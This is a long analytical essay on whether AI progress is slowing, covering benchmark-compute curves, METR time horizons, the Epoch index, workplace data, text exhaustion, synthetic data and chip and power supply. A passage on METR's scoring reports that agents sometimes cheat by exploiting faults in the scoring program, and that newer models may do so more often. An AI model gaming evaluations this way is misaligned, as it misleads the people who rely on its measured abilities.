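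For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve to show how the 98th percentile of scores changes as compute rises. They avoided the single best score because it may be due to luck or cheating. For example, one modified version of a model with a billion weights, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next best version of the same model scored 36%.

The main test was whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. If it held, about 98% of the newer models would score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

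| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Rose early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |

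So on the first four, two years of better methods did little to raise the scores achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute, while more compute still raised scores. Mathematics is the clearest exception. Newer models repeatedly scored above the old curve, and among the most recent ones the gains came mainly at high compute.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the relationship for the stable tasks when they call it nearly deterministic. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. They also compared periods only where the amounts of compute overlapped, so their results show stability over time but don't show that the curves hold for much larger models. Like the Chinchilla formula, the fitted curve can never fall as compute increases.

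Scores were less orderly for pre-trained models without further training, and larger ones often scored below smaller ones from other families. Further training raised scores most on mathematics and instruction-following and much less on knowledge, which may explain why the mathematics curve moves. Zhang and colleagues count only pre-training compute, so if developers use more compute for RL, the resulting gain looks like progress at fixed compute, though it may partly come from the extra compute.

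Leaked test questions could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues checked for leaks by comparing leading models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their results on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their results on the older set predicted, but with 90 models the difference could easily be chance. A large leak is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

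Among leading commercial models whose compute is known, scores on graduate-level science still rose with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. When Zhang and colleagues broke the six leaderboard scores into independent components, three components accounted for about 95% of the variation between models. Only the first clearly rose with compute, and the other two were almost flat. More compute seems to improve models generally across many tests, but to have much less to do with why one model is better at mathematics and another at following instructions.

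### When small models beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar leaderboards. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights.

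Hooker (2024) had given the same examples a year earlier in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The paper also plotted every large model on the Open LLM Leaderboard that scored below the best small model of its day, with 13 billion weights as the dividing line. The number of such large models grew over two years. Hooker explains that cleaner data and better training methods can make up for having fewer weights. A small model can also learn from a large one's output, which is called distillation, or get better results by reasoning step by step.

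Hooker is right that size alone is a poor guide to ability, and this counts against laws that judge a model's risk by its training compute, which she criticised in 2024. But whether scaling appears to be dying depends heavily on the choice of test. Zhang and colleagues repeated her analysis on both versions of the leaderboard. Most of the tests on the older version, which she had used, were saturated. On the newer version, results varied by subject. The attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead.

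The advantage of size had grown. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much a given proportional increase in the number of weights adds to the log-odds of a right answer. Between the earliest and latest models, this estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on the mathematics and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. The models differ in many ways besides size, so the estimates don't isolate its effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that size has stopped mattering.

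A small model can take as much compute to train as a large one. Training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 13 billion weights that reads 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as a model ten times larger that reads a tenth of the text. Developers often choose the small model because it costs less to run. Ranking models by number of weights can therefore miss growth in training compute. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that this compute can grow while models stay the same size, as it did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

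The deeper problem is that Hooker's examples compare new small models with old large ones. They show that smaller models can now match earlier performance, which would happen whether or not there was a limit on new performance. Better data that lifts an 8-billion-weight model past Falcon might lift a 180-billion-weight model higher still. To find evidence of a limit, researchers would have to train large and small models with the same up-to-date methods and see the large ones do no better on a test where higher scores were still possible. Where distillation is involved, the small model's success also depends on somebody having trained a large one first.

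Hooker's position is narrower than her title. In a 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she called the scaling laws broken and said that "just making the model bigger is done". Yet she saw good returns from RL and test-time compute, which her company, Adaption Labs, relies on. When pressed on the claim of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that pre-training continues to bring gains, she allowed that it might, but said she didn't expect anyone to quadruple the size of their model in the next year. Her forecast is about what developers will choose to pay for, so it could come true even if every larger model would have been better.

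## Is progress at the frontier slowing down?

Two long-running measures track the most capable, or "frontier", models. One is the length of task that models can complete, and the other combines scores from many benchmarks. Both rose faster after early 2024, and neither showed a slowdown by late 2026. The case for a slowdown now rests mainly on work that a computer can't grade and the messy jobs that AI companies give their own models, which neither measure covers.

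### How METR measures task length

METR, a non-profit, tests AI agents, which are models with tools such as the ability to run code. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people with about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the same tasks as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

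Each agent attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and σ is the S-shaped function from the benchmark formula above. h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the agent has a 77% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 35% on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works on them, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

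A 50% chance of success is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

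### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR's first series, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and remeasured 14 models.

| Model | Released | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
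|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

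On the new tasks, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, but over the full series since 2019 it doubled every 196 days. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year at the 89-day rate, compared with about 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate.

The recent rate is also the least certain, because it rests on few models and depends on the start date the analyst chooses. It also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the task suite, although the model was the same. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

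By then the best agents were solving nearly every task in the set. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

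METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, because the old tasks could no longer have shown whether growth was continuing or had stopped. It describes publicly available models as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially.

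### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the benchmark formula given earlier, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues built the index because any single test distinguishes between models for only a short time.

The index avoids this problem by linking tests through the models they share. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test, and model Y scores 95% on that test and 50% on a hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the formula puts both Y and the hard test about 2.9 units above X and the easy test. Model Z scores 95% on the hard test, which puts it another 2.9 units above Y. X and Z are now on the same scale, even if no single test could compare them. The actual calculation estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, then converts them to a more convenient range. Because the result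 is an interval scale, a change in its slope is meaningful, provided the formula is right.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. The index puts GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and its pace has been fairly steady since.

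The two series give similar estimates of recent gains. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index. A rise of fifteen points a year would therefore mean three doublings a year, or one every four months.

The agreement between the two measures is limited evidence, because both rely disproportionately on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but noted that progress may not have sped up on work whose results are harder to check. If developers train hardest on what the tests measure, both measures will rise together even if abilities in general are improving more slowly.

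Another gap in the evidence is that outsiders see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the blogger Zvi accepts that public models alone fit a steady pace with one step up at Claude Mythos, but he thinks unreleased models show a real acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic roughly twice as fast as before, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

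### Two announcements of a plateau

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a related argument about pure scaling in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

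Broad measures of capability kept rising. The time horizon rose from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 by that November. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI recorded 49% for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Piper (2025), in *It’s getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, cited o3 as evidence that progress had not stalled, and argued that progress had become less visible to casual users because it now came in specialised areas.

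Pre-training could still be slowing down despite these results, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Sutskever was talking only about pre-training, but much of the public thought he meant the whole field. Even for pre-training, the evidence of a slowdown was that products were disappointing, while GPT-4.5's loss still followed the scaling laws.

GPT-5 brought a second round of disappointment in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's original result for its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by Grok 4. At 80% success, the horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One reader took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of explosive progress, and doubted that any model would match its steepest curve, which reached four hours at 80%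 success by the end of 2025.

No model that METR had measured by the end of the year met the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 then held METR's record at 50% success, but *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, from The Decoder, gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its tasks in between, but on this measure the forecast that seemed refuted in August turned out to be only a few months early. GPT-5 was a small step, but step sizes in this series vary a lot, so it is weak evidence about the size of the next one.

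Marcus had better arguments in May 2026, when the result for Mythos caused alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that 50% success is a low bar, that the chart covers software work and not general intelligence, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. He added that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. The first two points limit what the chart can show. If he is right about tools, larger models account for less of the gain, but the systems people use were still getting better.

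A new model can also disappoint its users while its scores rise. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and kept using a competitor. This is one user's opinion, but neither main series would show such a decline unless it also caused failures on the test tasks.

### When tests run out of hard questions

As a benchmark saturates, percentage scores flatten, which looks like a plateau, but the point estimate of a time horizon may jump even when the model has improved only a little. METR needs some tasks that the agent fails in order to estimate a horizon, and once few of those are left, the data fit a horizon of 15 hours about as well as one of 50.

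Adding hard tasks narrows the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones. Harder benchmarks can also be added to the index, but only if some models have middling scores on both the old tests and the new. These additions are slow and expensive because somebody has to write each long task and ideally pay several people to attempt it.

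Leaked answers may also inflate the results. Many of METR's tasks come from a collection called HCAST. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin estimates that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original set carried some risk of contamination. About a third had solutions that a model could have seen in training. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions, part of the measured growth is recall. But contamination can't easily explain continued gains on tasks that METR wrote recently and kept private.

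The results also depend on how METR treats cheating, such as an agent exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches for suspicious attempts automatically and by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent passes a ten-hour task in four of six attempts but cheats in two of those four. Its success rate is 67% if every pass counts, 50% if METR discards the two cheating attempts, and 33% if it scores them as failures. With only 31 long tasks, a few such decisions could change the horizon noticeably. If newer models cheat more often, the choice of rule changes the apparent rate of progress too.

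### How far to trust the human timings

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a couple of people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) took this uncertainty into account in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

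If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, GPT-4's horizon becomes 7 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's becomes 640. The ratio between them stays the same, so the doubling time, which depends only on that ratio, doesn't change.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. If those people worked twice as fast as the people timed on short tasks, the long tasks would take ordinary professionals twice as long as METR recorded. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter. This bias would mean METR had understated progress.

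Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by an equal amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely got harder for AI as they got longer. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

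This casts doubt on part of the acceleration in 2024, but it doesn't explain the rise that followed. The horizon went from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December, and most of that increase was in the range where extra minutes mean little. It then rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, entirely above that range. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, though the intervals around both figures are wide.

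The data also cannot establish what shape the curve will have later. METR reports that an exponential fits its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finds that the data are consistent with several growth curves.

If progress follows an S-curve, an approaching ceiling would be hard to detect. On a standard logistic curve, the percentage by which the horizon falls below the original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached, so it is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half. A 50% shortfall is one doubling, or about four months' delay at the recent rate. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of more than four, so a ceiling only twice as high as today's horizon could still go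 undetected. This series is therefore good evidence that progress has not slowed recently, but poor evidence about the next few years.

### Work that a computer can't mark

Both series measure mostly verifiable tasks. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. Witkin notes that no model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

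The November update tested judgement directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers marked the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for research, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth pursuing and whether an argument holds up, often long before they have results.

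These scores are low, but they don't yet show how fast models are improving, because there is no earlier run of the same trial to compare them with. Counting only useful designs can also hide steady improvement, since a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. If METR repeats the trial and also grades the failures by how close they came, researchers will be able to see whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

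Another METR measure, applied to two generations of models, shows a small gain from a very low start. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person get equal value for money. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human labour. Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

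Automatic marking alone doesn't make a task easy for AI. Training times are easy to verify, but this contest also needed new ideas in a field that people had already searched thoroughly. The human contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### Benchmarks against the workplace

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts mislead even about coding and AI research. His *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's November update, compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calculates that agents succeed at 80% of real tasks only when the work would take a human up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These limits are called 80% horizons, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 times higher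 for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Two factors together could more than explain the large difference in level, though neither would explain all of it alone. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam himself cites an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times faster. According to the LessWrong reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are also about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones pull the true figure down. Both are rough estimates, so this shows only that the two sets of figures can be reconciled.

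The difference in growth is the stronger argument for a slowdown, but METR gives successive models the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and may try harder jobs as the agents improve. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from monitoring to writing serving code, overall success would drop by more than five percentage points with no change in the agents. A shift in the other direction, or better instructions from researchers, would make the agents look better than they are.

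OpenAI's own figures show rapid improvement on longer tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates gives a rough estimate of the time horizon for that month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
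| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this calculation, the same records support both sides. The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says. They diverged because success rose a lot on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

The 80% row is the weaker of the two because it estimates success on tasks of about 15 minutes from results on tasks of over two hours. METR (2026) warns of this problem in its own method, where better results on long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Naam's claim of slow growth needs support from OpenAI's results on short tasks, but vague requests and broken tools affect those tasks most, and a better model can't always overcome these problems.

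METR's chart shows how fast agents are improving at well-specified work, while the company records show how often they finish what busy researchers ask for. The records are more relevant to deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. They don't show a plateau, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. To find out whether workplace ability is growing more slowly than test scores, a company would have to give each new model the same set of real research tasks under the same conditions.

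## Could data, computing power or money run out?

Progress has so far depended on inputs that multiply every year, so it could stall for lack of them even if models could still learn from more. Stanford's AI100 panel thinks new data and affordable compute are already running short.

Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the 12 takeaways of the panel's report. In the last, which is much less gloomy, the panel expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace continues. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the institute that also runs AI100, states that AI capability "is not plateauing". These claims are compatible with a shortage of inputs, which can begin well before results suffer. The panel's report isn't wholly independent evidence against scaling, since Constantin names Sara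 Hooker among the panel's 12 members. The takeaways also don't give the amount of data or compute left, which a forecast needs.

### How much text is left

The standard estimate, from Villalobos and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2024), is that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to match that stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

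A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between larger models and more text, the text they need grows by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, each year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens becomes 300 trillion in 3.7 years, around the start of 2028. Because the growth is exponential, even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would move the date by less than three years.

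The text could also run out sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, while training compute has kept rising. If model sizes stay fixed, all the extra pre-training compute would have to go into training on more tokens, and 15 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in under two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the leading companies no longer publish model sizes and now spend part of their training compute on RL.

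Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* describes the coming exhaustion of text as a possible "structural ceiling". The projected exhaustion date is only the point at which a single training run would use the whole stock of text once. Developers could then train on it again, add text written by models, or turn to private documents, images and video.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. They trained models with up to 9 billion weights and fitted the formula

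D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))).

U is the amount of unique text, r is the number of times it is repeated after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have improved the model equally. R*, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, was about 15.4.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text | How long this postpones the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the stock | – |
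| 4 | 3.7 times | 1.6 years |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 2.9 years |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 3.4 years |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times | 3.5 years |

The last column assumes that the need for text keeps growing 2.2-fold a year. Training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text, but repeating it more than 40 times adds little. The formula therefore implies a limit to how much repetition can help, but a developer would take years to reach it.

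Actual training can go worse than this, because a model trained too many times on a small collection memorises it and predicts new text less well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked how well a developer could train a model with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. Their main remedy was weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. With both methods, training needed 5.2 times less text than the usual approach of repeating data and enlarging the model.

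A fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by another two years. But Kim and colleagues measured that saving on 200 million tokens, around a millionth of the public stock, and only projected it to larger amounts. Achieving it also takes a great deal of compute, so it helps a developer who is short of text but has plenty of chips.

Chen and colleagues found a remedy that needs less compute. They trained models for ten passes over 100 million unique tokens, and made each model run the same block of layers several times before producing an answer. This makes the network deeper without adding weights that could store memorised text. Overfitting fell as the number of loops rose, and the looped models matched the best loss of an ordinary transformer with carefully tuned weight decay, using 2.2 times less compute. According to the same paper, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) found that at a fixed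 weight decay the penalty for overfitting grows as a power law in model size. If so, a weight decay that works in a small trial will be too weak for a large model, and a developer who copies it may wrongly conclude that the model can't learn any more from the text.

Nobody knows how much further such savings can go. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares its writer, who needed 50 hours of supervised driving before the licence test in Florida, with the robotaxi company Waymo's system, which has driven over 200 million miles. The writer also had years of practice at seeing and moving about, and a brain shaped by evolution, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the comparison suggests that current methods waste much of their data.

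### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces, such as rewritten web pages, invented textbook chapters or worked solutions to problems. It can contain new information if another process adds it. For example, a model might write a hundred attempted proofs and a program might keep the three valid ones. Without such a check, a model trained on another model's text mostly learns information the other model already had, including its mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pre-training.

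Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described the main danger in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Each generation got worse at predicting the original text, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each generation of models learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first batch doesn't mention the disease, in which case no later model can learn of it. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%. A subject that appears in half the documents has almost no chance of vanishing. The models therefore lose rare knowledge first and drift towards what is common. Imperfect learning at each step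 adds further errors.

This is true degradation, but it depends on discarding the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers add synthetic text to their existing data instead of replacing it. They compared the two policies using linear regression, a simple statistical model. When each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so it was ten times as large after ten. When the data accumulated, the nth generation added only 1/n² as much error as the first. The total is then 1.55 times the first generation's error after ten generations, and it stays below 1.65 times however many follow. In experiments with language models and image generators, the models also collapsed only when the data was replaced.

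Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much milder damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. So collapse is a poor reason to expect leading models to get worse, as long as their developers keep the old text and can recognise machine-written pages in the new text. But 1.55 is still more than 1, so in this simple setting accumulated synthetic data does limited harm but doesn't help. Avoiding collapse therefore doesn't solve the shortage. To do that, synthetic text needs a source of new information, which is more often available in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, than in history or law.

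### How fast the supply of chips is growing

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's estimates for all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast low-precision kind, grew 2.6-fold, and their combined capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

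The second figure is higher because an agent that works through a long document needs memory and fast connections as much as arithmetic, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved most in those two areas. The figure is based on calculated potential, and one of the newest systems delivered about half of its potential in a check using the model Kimi K3. Another gain this large is also unlikely. Epoch estimates that going from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 raised each chip's capacity for agents eightfold, while the next step, to the VR200, should raise it about 2.2-fold.

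Sales figures also suggest slower growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. If sales keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the stock's growth will fall towards that rate.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a reason to expect a lasting slowdown. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. A vast amount of digital text was also available. AI companies have been using up this existing capacity and text, and once they are gone, the companies will depend on new factories and power stations. The article claims that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That is nearly fivefold a year,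 which looks high beside Epoch's 2.6-fold growth in peak speed, but the argument would hold with a smaller figure.

Training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for ever. Suppose the largest run uses 2% of the world's AI computing power and grows fivefold a year, while the total grows 2.6-fold. The run's share would nearly double every year and reach 100% in about six years. Long before that, the company training the model would have no chips left for its customers or its experiments.

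### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI examined these limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* by estimating the largest training run each constraint would allow. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
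|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as chips exchange results | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest of these constraints. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, drew about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation. Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times longer. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or nearly 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

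Text looks like less of a constraint if models can train on it more than once. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a run of this size needs about 800 trillion tokens, or 2.7 passes through the 300-trillion-token stock. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that much repetition would lose almost nothing. Training a smaller model at 100 tokens per weight, to make it cheaper to run, would take about six passes, which is also tolerable.

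Training compute initially grew as forecast. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That matches fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4. At the same rate, a training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. Later models are harder to compare with the forecast because developers disclose less about them.

Sites have also been growing. In March 2025 the company Crusoe announced that it would expand the site it was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts, already within the study's range for 2030. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 by 2030. The 2030 figure averages 108 gigawatts, so a 6-gigawatt training run would take only about a twentieth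 of it. Getting that much power to one site, or to a few linked ones, on time is harder, because companies bring out new models within months while grids take years to build. Local consent may also be hard to get. Constantin reports that in November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

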